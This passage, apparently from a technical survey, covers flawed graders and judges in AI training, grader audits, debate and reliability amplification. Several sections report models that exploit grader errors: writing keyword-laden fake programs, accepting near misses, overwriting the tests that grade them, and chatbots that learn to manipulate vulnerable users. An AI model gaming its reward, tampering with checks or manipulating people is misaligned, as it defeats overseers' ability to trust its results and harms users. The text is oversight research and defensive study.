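| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
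| Accepts every answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts every answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Egashira and colleagues describe random errors as delaying learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training when the grader rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer written in English. Nearly all right answers failed at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose. A model cannot avoid false negatives this way if the grader rejects every answer in one subject, because it then gets no useful signal in that subject.

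With systematic false positives, the models learned to trigger the error. When the grader accepted near misses, almost all wrong answers were close enough to be accepted after about 50 steps. Every answer in a group then got the same mark, and progress stopped. Accepting wrong answers that contained the keyword "python" did more damage, because the models also began to write text that resembled a program, followed by an invented result, and lost the arithmetic ability they had before training.

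J does not predict this collapse. The grader with the keyword error accepts every right answer, so its J is 1 minus its false positive rate and can't be negative. Suppose that 5 of a model's 100 answers contain the keyword and are wrong, and that 20% of the other 95 are right. The grader then accepts 5 of the 81 wrong answers, so J is 0.94. But an answer with the keyword is always rewarded, while other answers are rewarded only 20% of the time. Training therefore makes the keyword more common, because the model can add it to any answer but can't reliably produce right answers. Boosting likewise shifts weight toward wrong labels that were rare at the start.

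Reducing the grader's error rate does not always help. In one variant, the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than a grader that accepted both kinds, but the final accuracy was lower. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushed the models toward overestimating or underestimating.

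### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the different outcomes by two properties of the trigger. One is how often the model's answers contain it before training. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures how good those answers are. To calculate it, they take every answer that contains the trigger, look up the advantage that a perfect grader would give it, and average:

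C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y),

where S_t is the set of answers y that contain the trigger t, and A* is the advantage under perfect grading. If one of four answers to a problem is right, its A* is 1.73 and that of each wrong answer is −0.58. A trigger that occurs in two of the wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58. One that occurs in the right answer and one wrong answer has +0.58.

They tested this on OLMo with 51 three-word phrases from its own answers, training a separate model for each. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

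| Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Share right after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Frequent phrases that tended to occur in wrong answers led to collapse. Rare ones mostly disappeared during training, because learning to give right answers also made them less common. Phrases that tended to occur in right answers led to a plateau even if they were rare, because they spread along with the right answers.

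Gupta and Joshi summarize the result as a drop in accuracy that varies with the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat these as two separate factors, and the table supports doing so. The products for the four phrases are about −0.017, −0.008, +0.033 and +0.011. The third is the largest in magnitude, but the first phrase reduced accuracy far more.

The harm from a false positive also depends on how consistently the grader makes the error. When the grader accepted answers with "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the error. The error had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, because it never wrote "python" in its answers. OLMo3-32B collapsed just as the smaller models had, so size alone did not protect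 against the error.

Arunkumar and colleagues found similar differences on another task. They trained a model with four billion parameters to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which facts had decided each case, so it could score each explanation exactly. Training on this exact score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. They also trained on a grader that checked only whether the facts in an explanation were sufficient to settle the decision, without penalizing irrelevant ones. The average mark from this grader reached 0.940, but the exact score fell to 0.667.

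Before training, that grader had scored the worse of two explanations higher in 20.8% of comparisons, so it was well above chance on average. Random errors slowed learning but did not reverse it. In ten repetitions with other models and settings, training on the over-accepting grader always produced a lower true score than training on the exact score, though the gap varied widely.

### Natural errors in tests and AI judges

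Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to their grader, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used set of tests. The roughly three tests that come with each MBPP problem sometimes accept a wrong program, and they accept that program every time it is submitted. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of these problems, once with the original tests and once with about a hundred other tests per problem instead.

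The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained on them was only 0.20 points less accurate on new problems than the other model. The upper limit of the estimated gap was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models also stayed within this margin. Nearly half of the falsely accepted programs were clearly wrong when Zhang checked them against written rules. However, the share of false acceptances did not grow over 400 steps, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs.

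This fits the explanation in terms of triggers. A loophole that works for only one program on one problem gives the model no habit to carry over to other problems. In the largest group of false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang examined were different. The result covers only small models and short training runs, so a larger model or longer training might still find a more general loophole.

AI judges have more general weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe one judge that caused 5 of 10 training runs on math problems to collapse, and another that led a model to produce the same short phrase in 94% of its outputs. Judges can also do harm without such obvious signs. In one comparison, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If right and wrong answers are equally common, 81% accuracy means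 a J of 0.62, which should have been more than enough to improve the model.

Whether a model finds an available exploit depends partly on what it has learned before. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, models could overwrite the tests that graded them, but only two of eight learned to do so by reinforcement alone. The researchers then trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true accuracy collapsed.

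### Is reinforcement learning fault tolerant?

According to a long-standing argument in AI alignment, reinforcement learning works well even if the supervisor occasionally fails. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the supervisor fails 1% of the time, the failures change the expected reward by at most 0.01. A model that maximizes reward should therefore avoid actions much worse than the best one.

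Suppose the grader gives each action its true reward R with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise gives a reward between 0 and 1 that an adversary may choose. The action's expected reward then lies between (1 − ε)R and (1 − ε)R + ε. If the model picks the action with the highest expected reward, that action's true reward is at most ε/(1 − ε) below the best available. If the grader fails 1% of the time, the loss is at most about 0.0101. Kearns and Li's limit for learning from malicious examples has the same form.

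The calculation assumes that the supervisor has at most a 1% chance of failing on any given answer. If 1% is only an average over the model's current answers, the supervisor might always fail on one rare kind of answer and never on the others. The average reward would be off by 0.01 at first, but a model that learned to give only that kind of answer could earn the full reward while its true reward fell to zero. The Massart noise condition likewise bounds the error rate on every example, not just on average.

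The experiments support the argument only for random errors. A grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's accuracy on the decimal sums by only 3.4 points. The keyword error removed almost all of that accuracy, and in OLMo's case the grader's false positive rate was very low when training began. A 1% error rate on a sample is therefore a poor guide to the outcome of training unless the errors are known to be random.

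Some researchers defend a weaker claim, that training can tolerate a supervisor's errors if they can be corrected along the way. Developers who train a model on human ratings usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. If the main model learns to exploit an error in the predictions, people rate the new answers correctly and the developers retrain the reward model. On this view, exploitable errors increase the number of human ratings needed but do not make training fail. Critics reply that this number could become very large, and that the method stops working once people cannot recognize the errors themselves.

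Some evidence suggests that correcting the grader helps. Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the perfect grader every tenth step meant that progress was delayed rather than stopped at a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger. In another experiment, researchers retrained an AI judge on false positives found in advance. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

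Correcting for grader errors also depends on information from outside the training loop. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers generally cannot use what they observe during training to detect wrong answers that the grader accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing right answers. They add feedback from audits, in which someone checks whether selected answers are right. With enough weight on this feedback, an update makes accepted wrong answers less likely and right answers more likely. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers was enough to achieve both effects.

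### Learning from people who can be misled

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. More ratings from the same people would not have corrected the models, because the raters were making the mistakes.

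Marcus Williams and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots could learn to recognize them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with everyone else. The error rate was 2% across all users but 100% among the users who were easy to manipulate.

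Later experiments used AI judges, whose errors researchers can control or measure more easily. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers gave judges eight known biases. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer when the bias was less related to the task. In another experiment, an AI judge compared medical answers with a list of criteria. As training went on, a weak judge credited the model with meeting more of the criteria, but the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

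## Relying on a fallible judge in long chains of reasoning

Some answers are too long or too hard for a supervisor to judge as a whole. A research report may rest on hundreds of calculations and readings of sources, and nobody may have time to check them all. A common proposal is to split the question into small parts, answer each one, and combine the answers. The conclusion then depends on many small judgments, and even a careful judge will get some wrong.

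If a conclusion depends on ten steps all being right, and each step fails independently 1% of the time, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With 100 steps, it is 63%. Keeping it at 10% over 1,000 steps requires a failure rate of about 0.01% per step. Unlike a boosted vote, in which accurate rules can outvote a wrong one, such a chain has no protection against a single failed step.

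### One wrong answer about primes

In *Handling adversarial errors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in which a single error spoils the result. An AI system is trained to say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To grade its answer, the training scheme has it answer the same question for the ranges 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards it if the three answers are consistent. The scheme then picks one of the halves at random and grades that answer in the same way. After about 13 halvings, only one number is left, and a person checks by hand whether it is prime.

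A system that would pass every possible check must be right about everything. It is right about single numbers, so its consistent answers about pairs are right too, and so on up to the full range. But suppose the system counts 1 as a prime and makes no other mistake about single numbers.

| Range | Number of primes | Right answer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8,000 | 1,007 | odd | even |
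| 1 to 4,000 | 550 | even | odd |
| 4,001 to 8,000 | 457 | odd | odd |
| 1 to 2,000 | 303 | odd | even |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 247 | odd | odd |

The system's answers are consistent at every level, since odd plus odd is even and even plus odd is odd, so every comparison passes although the final answer is wrong. Only the hand check on the number 1 can reveal the mistake, and a random path reaches that number with probability 1/8000. With 1,000 random checks, the chance of finding the mistake is still less than 12%.

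The system's error rate on single numbers is only 0.0125%. If it instead got a random 1% of them wrong, its answer for a range of 100 numbers would be right 57% of the time, and its answer for all 8,000 would be no better than a coin toss.

Training corrects such a mistake very slowly. Christiano calculates that even a system that starts out undecided about the number 1 will make about 8,000 errors on average before it learns the right answer, though one correction should have been enough.

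### Errors at the worst points

Learning theory can often bound the total number of mistakes a system makes, but it offers few guarantees about when they occur. Christiano therefore wants training schemes to survive a small number of errors even if they occur at the worst possible times. The alternatives he considers are to give up supervised learning or to understand it well enough to control its errors, and he thinks both are much harder.

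Christiano's demand is useful even if nobody places the errors deliberately. If a few badly placed errors can ruin a scheme, it may be giving the system too little feedback on the most important questions. In the prime-number example, the result depends on one number that the random checks almost never reach. Christiano concludes that such a scheme needs a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising.

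A limit on mistakes also has to count the ones nobody notices. If a person reviews a random 1% of a system's decisions, they correct only about one bad decision in 100, on average. A guarantee of at most ten corrected mistakes therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

Christiano also describes two scenarios, which he calls outlandish, in which errors would fall at the worst points. Training might select a system that performs well only to survive selection and behaves differently when the stakes are high. Or a system might conclude that it is in a simulation that will soon end, and act strangely as a result. A scheme that survives a few errors could recover from either, as long as the system keeps learning from feedback.

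### Reliability amplification

Reliability amplification extends majority voting to AI agents that answer open-ended questions, where two good answers may look different. Its simplest form has three steps.

1. Draw three agents, each of which has a small probability ε of being bad.
2. Let them discuss the question, then have each propose an answer.
3. Let each agent approve any of the three proposals, and choose at random among those with the most approvals.

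If ε is 1%, at least two of the three agents are bad about 0.03% of the time, and the procedure then fails. Exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time. Choosing a proposal at random in these cases would pick the bad one a third of the time, so the total failure rate would still be about 1%. The improvement comes entirely from the good agents' ability to recognize a good proposal. If they always recognize it, the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε². If the bad proposal still wins in a tenth of the cases with exactly one bad agent, the total failure rate is 0.32%.

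The timing of the vote also matters. In the best case, if three agents vote on each of ten steps, the whole chain fails only 0.3% of the time. If three agents each complete the chain alone and then vote on the results, the failure rate is 2.6%, higher than that of a single step. Reliability amplification therefore works best when applied before errors accumulate.

The best case requires the agents to fail independently, with a small probability on every question. If each agent has a 60% chance of failing on a question, a majority vote of three fails on it 65% of the time. Copies of one model may also fail together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between the errors of repeated judgments of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By Kish's formula, three such judgments are equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes for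 Qwen3 and 1.3 for MiniMax.

The good agents must also be able to agree. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each of three agents picks an answer at random. If agents with different good answers cannot recognize that the others' answers are also good, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1%. Long tasks make agreement harder, because choosing one agent's first step may commit the group to a plan that only that agent understands. If that agent fails later, the other two cannot take over unless all three have worked out a shared plan.

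Finally, the agents must be roughly equal in ability. The chance that at least one of the three is bad is about 3ε, so if a bad agent could persuade the other two of anything, the group would be less reliable than a single agent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that discussion can make a panel of AI judges less accurate even when most of them start with a correct belief. They formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to judge statements about science and technology. In some panels, they instructed two copies to hold a correct general belief about the topic and the third to hold a false one. The majority in these panels was right 92.6% of the time before discussion, but only 81.9% of the time after a discussion that had to end in consensus. Because the beliefs came from instructions, the result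 may not apply to agents that fail for other reasons. In panels of seven judges that used different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Training may remove some of the errors without a vote. One alignment researcher began to test this on a scheme that alternates between having several copies of a model answer the parts of a question together and training a new version of the model on their combined answers. The researcher deliberately made the supervisor fail and found that the trained model could become more reliable than its supervisor. But the model was tiny, the tasks were easy and the training was short. Most of the other results only confirmed that the code worked as expected, or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments. The project ended before it reached its main question of how supervisor failures affect the scheme under reinforcement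 learning.

### Debate before a human judge

Random checks fail on the primes because they rarely reach the wrong answer. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, uses an opponent to find the wrong answer. Two AI systems argue before a human judge. One, usually called Alice, defends a claim and splits it into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, chooses which of these to attack. They continue until they reach a claim the judge can decide directly.

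If Alice wrongly says that the number of primes up to 8,000 is even, she can be asked whether each half of the range contains an even or odd number of primes, and Bob can choose a half she got wrong. After about 13 rounds of halving, the judge only has to decide whether a single number is prime. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Debate is efficient with your time*. For any yes-or-no question that a circuit with s logic gates can answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

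The conclusion then depends on very few rulings. If the judge wrongly believes that 1 is prime, Alice can defend the wrong total by telling this one lie and answering everything else correctly. Bob can find the lie but cannot win by pointing it out. Training would reward Alice for finding more questions on which the judge is wrong.

The problem also affects an argument for the safety of debate that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has outlined. The argument concerns an AI system that does AI research inside a company, where a few wrong answers could not cause a disaster. It aims to show that debate training keeps the share of wrong answers small enough. This requires, among other things, that human judges reliably reward correct answers to the questions that debates produce.

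UK AISI expects random judging errors to average out over training, so it is concerned with systematic error. An AI model would stand in for the human judges during training, so both the judges and the model imitating them must have limited systematic error. Researchers can test people on mathematics, where the right answer is known, but good results there may not carry over to other subjects. UK AISI leaves open how low the error must be, and it expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

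### Letting the opponent overwrite some answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a form of debate that allows for a judge with systematic errors. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which questions these are. An extra rule lets Bob choose a set of questions on which he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If R(x) = 1 means that question x is in this set, the rule requires

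Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε for x drawn from μ.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 1,000 equally likely questions have the answer "yes", and ε is 1%. Bob may then overwrite ten answers. If the judge would say "yes" to 520 of the questions, Bob can reduce this to 510, and Alice still wins. Under Irving's assumption, the judge is wrong on at most ten questions, so at least 510 must really have the answer "yes", and her win proves the claim. If the judge would say "yes" to only 505, Bob can reduce this to 495 and Alice loses, even though the claim may be true.

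The same reasoning applies to other claims. Bob could use his allowance to overwrite exactly the answers the judge got wrong. So if Alice has an argument that wins however Bob uses the allowance, it would also win before a judge who made no mistakes. If she loses, that only shows she had no argument that survives an ε-fraction of wrong answers. She would always lose when defending the claim about the number of primes, since Bob only has to overwrite one answer.

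This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving thinks some version of the guarantee probably holds for realistic debaters, but he is not confident.

Bob also cannot write down his decision for every possible question, because the list would be far too long. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, nicknamed Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate needs the judge's answer to a question, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether Bob may overwrite that answer. Testing Cliff on random questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would need to work out in advance which questions will matter, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid this.

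### Which questions the error rate must cover

The guarantee depends on the choice of μ, which could be a natural distribution, such as the questions that people normally answer, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. These can differ enormously. A judge that is wrong on 1% of a million natural questions gets 10,000 of them wrong. A dishonest debater could learn to steer debates toward those 10,000, and the judge could then be wrong nearly every time.

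A low error rate on natural questions is therefore not enough if Bob can overwrite the answers to only a fixed share of the questions in the debate. Overwriting 10 answers out of 1,000 does not protect against a judge who is wrong on 600 of them. The judge's error rate must be at most ε on the distribution of questions that the debate induces.

Developers could instead measure Bob's allowance on the natural distribution. With an allowance of 1% of a million questions, he could overwrite 10,000 answers, which might include the answers to every question relevant to the debate. This would keep Alice from winning with a false claim, but she could hardly ever win with a true one.

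Developers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. Seeing which questions come up does not show how often the judge gets them wrong, and Irving stresses that the limit on errors remains an assumption in both cases.

### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's proposal, the computer engineer Wei Dai questioned how anyone could check ε by experiment, since many of the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with the judge's.

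Irving replied that more effort, such as giving a team of experts plenty of time, sometimes produces more accurate answers. Comparing these with the judge's answers would give some information about ε if μ is known, but finding μ is itself difficult. He also suggested raising ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lowering it slightly, though he admitted that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which debate still works but does not show that the judge's error rate is below it.

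Wei Dai also doubted that arguments about hard questions could work under Bob's rule. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, only a tiny fraction of the possible questions to the oracle are relevant. Bob could overwrite the answers to all of these without exceeding his allowance, so Alice could win only if she could prove her claim without the oracle. This assumes that Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after hearing the main question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

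Irving's reply did not address this objection, which is strongest when μ covers a huge range of questions and the debate needs only a few of them. If μ is the induced distribution, Bob can overwrite only a small share of the relevant answers, but someone then has to justify the error rate on exactly those questions.

### Arguments that do not depend on any single step

Later work describes more precisely which arguments can survive a few errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with arguments whose flaw is too hard for either debater to find. In its protocol, Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's smaller claims instead of finding the false one. The protocol protects against false claims even when the conclusion depends on tiny changes in these probabilities, but it may then be unable to confirm true ones.

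*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the condition a rule of the game. Suppose Alice argues that most published papers on a topic support her claim, and says that two thirds do. If at most half really do, she must have described at least a sixth of all the papers falsely. Bob can pick a random paper from the two thirds and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a false description. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false description could be enough to create the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, Bob wins by showing that her argument is this sensitive to a single error.

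The sensitivity ρ is 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers. If the debate goes through d levels, each with sensitivity at most ρ, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, about 1,000 debates are enough to expect this to happen once. Checking every claim would take more than nine billion judgments if each claim had 99 parts. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses only the judge's answers to questions and no information about how the judge reaches them. Their guarantee holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

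The proof treats the judge's rulings at the bottom as correct. If the judge is wrong on a random 1% of them, an honest Alice loses about 1% of the debates. In the five-level example, a lying Alice may lose only 1.1%. Telling the two apart would take many debates and a very accurate estimate of the judge's error rate. If that rate varied with the subject, the comparison could easily mislead. Rejecting sensitive arguments therefore helps with errors in the claims, but the judge's rulings still need to be accurate.

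Arguments with enough redundancy may not need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers computations whose result stays the same when any ε-fraction of the human answers is wrong. In one of its protocols, a single AI system can prove the result to a checker who needs only about 1/ε human answers. For example, if more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The count of primes has no such redundancy, because a single wrong answer changes it.

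Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rewording questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This partly addresses Wei Dai's concern about hard questions, since some fragile arguments could be rebuilt with more evidence. But the extra answers help only if people do not share the same misconception.

### How often judges are wrong

Experiments with human judges give little reason to assume a small ε on difficult questions. In a study by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading a debate raised the share of people who chose the correct statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser did not help. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

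Debate clearly helped these judges, but they were still wrong 42% of the time. With an ε that large, a claim about a majority would still hold after Bob's overwriting only if more than 92% of the answers supported it. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so this 42% error rate does not describe human judgment in general. Confident judges were more reliable, but even those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75% of the time.

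Some of the errors are systematic. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people who judged debates about detective stories. Presentation tricks, such as jargon and extra length, moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) warns that some earlier successes of simple oversight methods probably depended on people knowing things the AI models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

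In the study by Carro and colleagues, AI judges that were not instructed to hold particular beliefs had mixed results after reading the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Increasing panels from three to seven AI judges did not reliably help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* offers a partial explanation. In its tests on code and logic, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly because the judge then accepted fewer wrong answers.

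### Training on misjudged debates

A few wrong rulings can cause many more mistakes in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who answer a series of questions and learn only from the judge's rulings. Let d be the number of mistakes the best method would make with a reliable judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems, k wrong rulings force any method to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k mistakes in the long run.

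If the judge gets 100 of 10,000 debates wrong and d is 10, there could be on the order of 1,000 wrong answers, ignoring constant factors. A 1% error rate in judging would then become a 10% error rate in the answers. These results already assume that the two debaters cooperate to learn the truth.

Debate is more fragile because the learner never sees the right answer, only a ruling on the arguments it chose. In one of the paper's examples, every question has the same answer, but one of the four possible debates about each question leads even a reliable judge to the wrong ruling. A random debate still gives the right ruling three quarters of the time, so the learner makes fewer than nine mistakes on average. But suppose the judge also rules for the wrong answer in a random third of the first 3k debates. Each of those rulings is then right with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and carries no information.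 The learner has to guess, so k misjudged debates lead to 1.5k mistakes on average.

These are worst cases, and in practice training by debate can keep a judge's error rate from rising. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, its accuracy fell during training because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's accuracy stayed stable for much longer. The model's best score was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with an exact answer checker.

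The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but it also left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, models trained by debate would probably learn to exploit the judge by default.

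## Measuring whether a supervisor is good enough

The guarantees for boosting, reinforcement learning and debate all assume some limit on the supervisor's errors. A developer can check in five steps whether a particular supervisor stays within that limit.

1. Decide what the labels are for and what counts as a wrong one.
2. Name the induced distribution, the mix of cases the supervisor will face once training has shifted it.
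3. Check a sample of the supervisor's labels against a better source of truth.
4. Split the errors by direction and by pattern.
5. Repeat the check during training.

The purpose of the labels comes first because it determines what counts as an error. As Gupta and Joshi note, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the model is supposed to learn valid reasoning. The purpose also determines how many errors are tolerable. If a recipient mislabels ten of her thousand emails, the labels are still good enough to estimate how much spam she gets. But in the AdaBoost example, the same ten mistakes removed the required edge after 17 rounds.

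### How many labels to audit

Suppose an expert rechecks n randomly chosen labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate is η, this happens with probability (1 − η)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for η gives about ln(20)/n, or 3/n. The expert can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 labels. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the expert finds one error and about 7.8/n if the expert finds three.

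How low the supervisor's error rate must be depends on how far training can shift the weights. If training can raise the weight of any case at most a hundredfold and the learner tolerates 10% wrong labels, the error rate before reweighting must be below 0.1%. Showing this takes about 3,000 audited labels without an error. SmoothBoost limits the increase by capping the weights. Picking the best of 16 answers also limits it, since any kind of answer becomes at most 16 times as common.

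A labeler's true error rate must be well below the limit for the labeler to pass this audit reliably. A labeler with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, makes no errors in 3,000 labels only 22% of the time. The expert must be even more accurate, because an expert who is wrong on 0.1% of labels would report about three errors in 3,000 correct labels.

Auditing the reweighted data directly takes fewer labels. If the expert checks 29 examples drawn in proportion to their current weights and finds no wrong labels, we can be 95% confident that wrong labels hold less than 10% of the weight. This result applies only to the current round. For 95% confidence in 20 such audits together, each needs 57 examples with no wrong labels, or 1,140 in all.

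### When training limits divergence instead

Reinforcement learning often has no cap on individual cases, only a KL penalty on the model's answers as a whole. If training changes an answer's probability from P to Q, the KL divergence is the sum of Q ln(Q/P) over all answers, measured in nats.

This quantity says little about rare cases. Suppose the answers that fool the grader had an original share of ε and now have a share of q. Sorting all answers into just two groups, those that fool the grader and the rest, cannot increase the divergence, so

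KL ≥ q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)).

The terms q ln q and (1 − q) ln(1 − q) add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1 − q) ln(1 − ε) is never negative. The right-hand side is therefore at least q ln(1/ε) − ln 2, which gives

q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

The table shows this limit for a divergence of 1 nat, the exact maximum from the first inequality, and the maximum under a hundredfold cap.

| Original share ε | Limit from the formula | Exact maximum | Maximum with a hundredfold cap |
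|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.8% | 35.7% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 24.5% | 22.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 18.4% | 15.5% | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 12.3% | 9.5% | 0.01% |

Making the errors ten times rarer at the start also makes their maximum share ten times smaller under a cap, but hardly changes it under a divergence limit. Keeping it below 10% with a divergence limit would require an original share below about 1.8 in a million, and demonstrating that would take about 1.7 million error-free labels. These are worst cases, since the model still has to find the answers that fool the grader. But Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse even though the false positive rate started very low, so developers who rely on a KL penalty need to audit the model's current answers.

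### Splitting errors by direction and pattern

A random sample may contain few of the cases that matter. If a model is right 90% of the time, 1,000 of its answers include only about 100 wrong ones. Even if the grader rejects all 100, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

Rare categories cause the same difficulty. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four programs that compare mathematical answers with an answer key. Sets and intervals made up 0.1% of the collected answers, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three. Xin wrote more of these answers and reported errors separately for 14 categories. Bounding the error rate at 1% in each of 14 categories takes about 4,200 error-free labels.

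The breakdown showed patterns that an average would hide. One program accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. It accepted them exactly when the right answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. In another program, 93% of the wrongful rejections came from spaces and punctuation, such as a period after the answer, which a developer could easily fix.

When training compares answers with each other, the grader's ranking matters more than its individual marks. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured how often a grader scored the worse of two explanations higher. A grader with an outdated set of access rules got 10.1% of decisions wrong but misranked only 4.2% of pairs, and training with outdated graders did no measurable harm. A grader that checked the final decision but not the reasons ranked explanations no better than chance. It soon gave every explanation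 the same mark, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

The audit by Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the kind of failure but not its size. The grader that ignored irrelevant facts lowered the true score by 0.218 in the original software, but by 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with other software. They recommend choosing a grader that underrates answers over one that overrates them, though they tested no model above four billion parameters.

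A small audit can also show which problems need better tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. The counts predicted which problems would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these false positives.

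### How often current graders err

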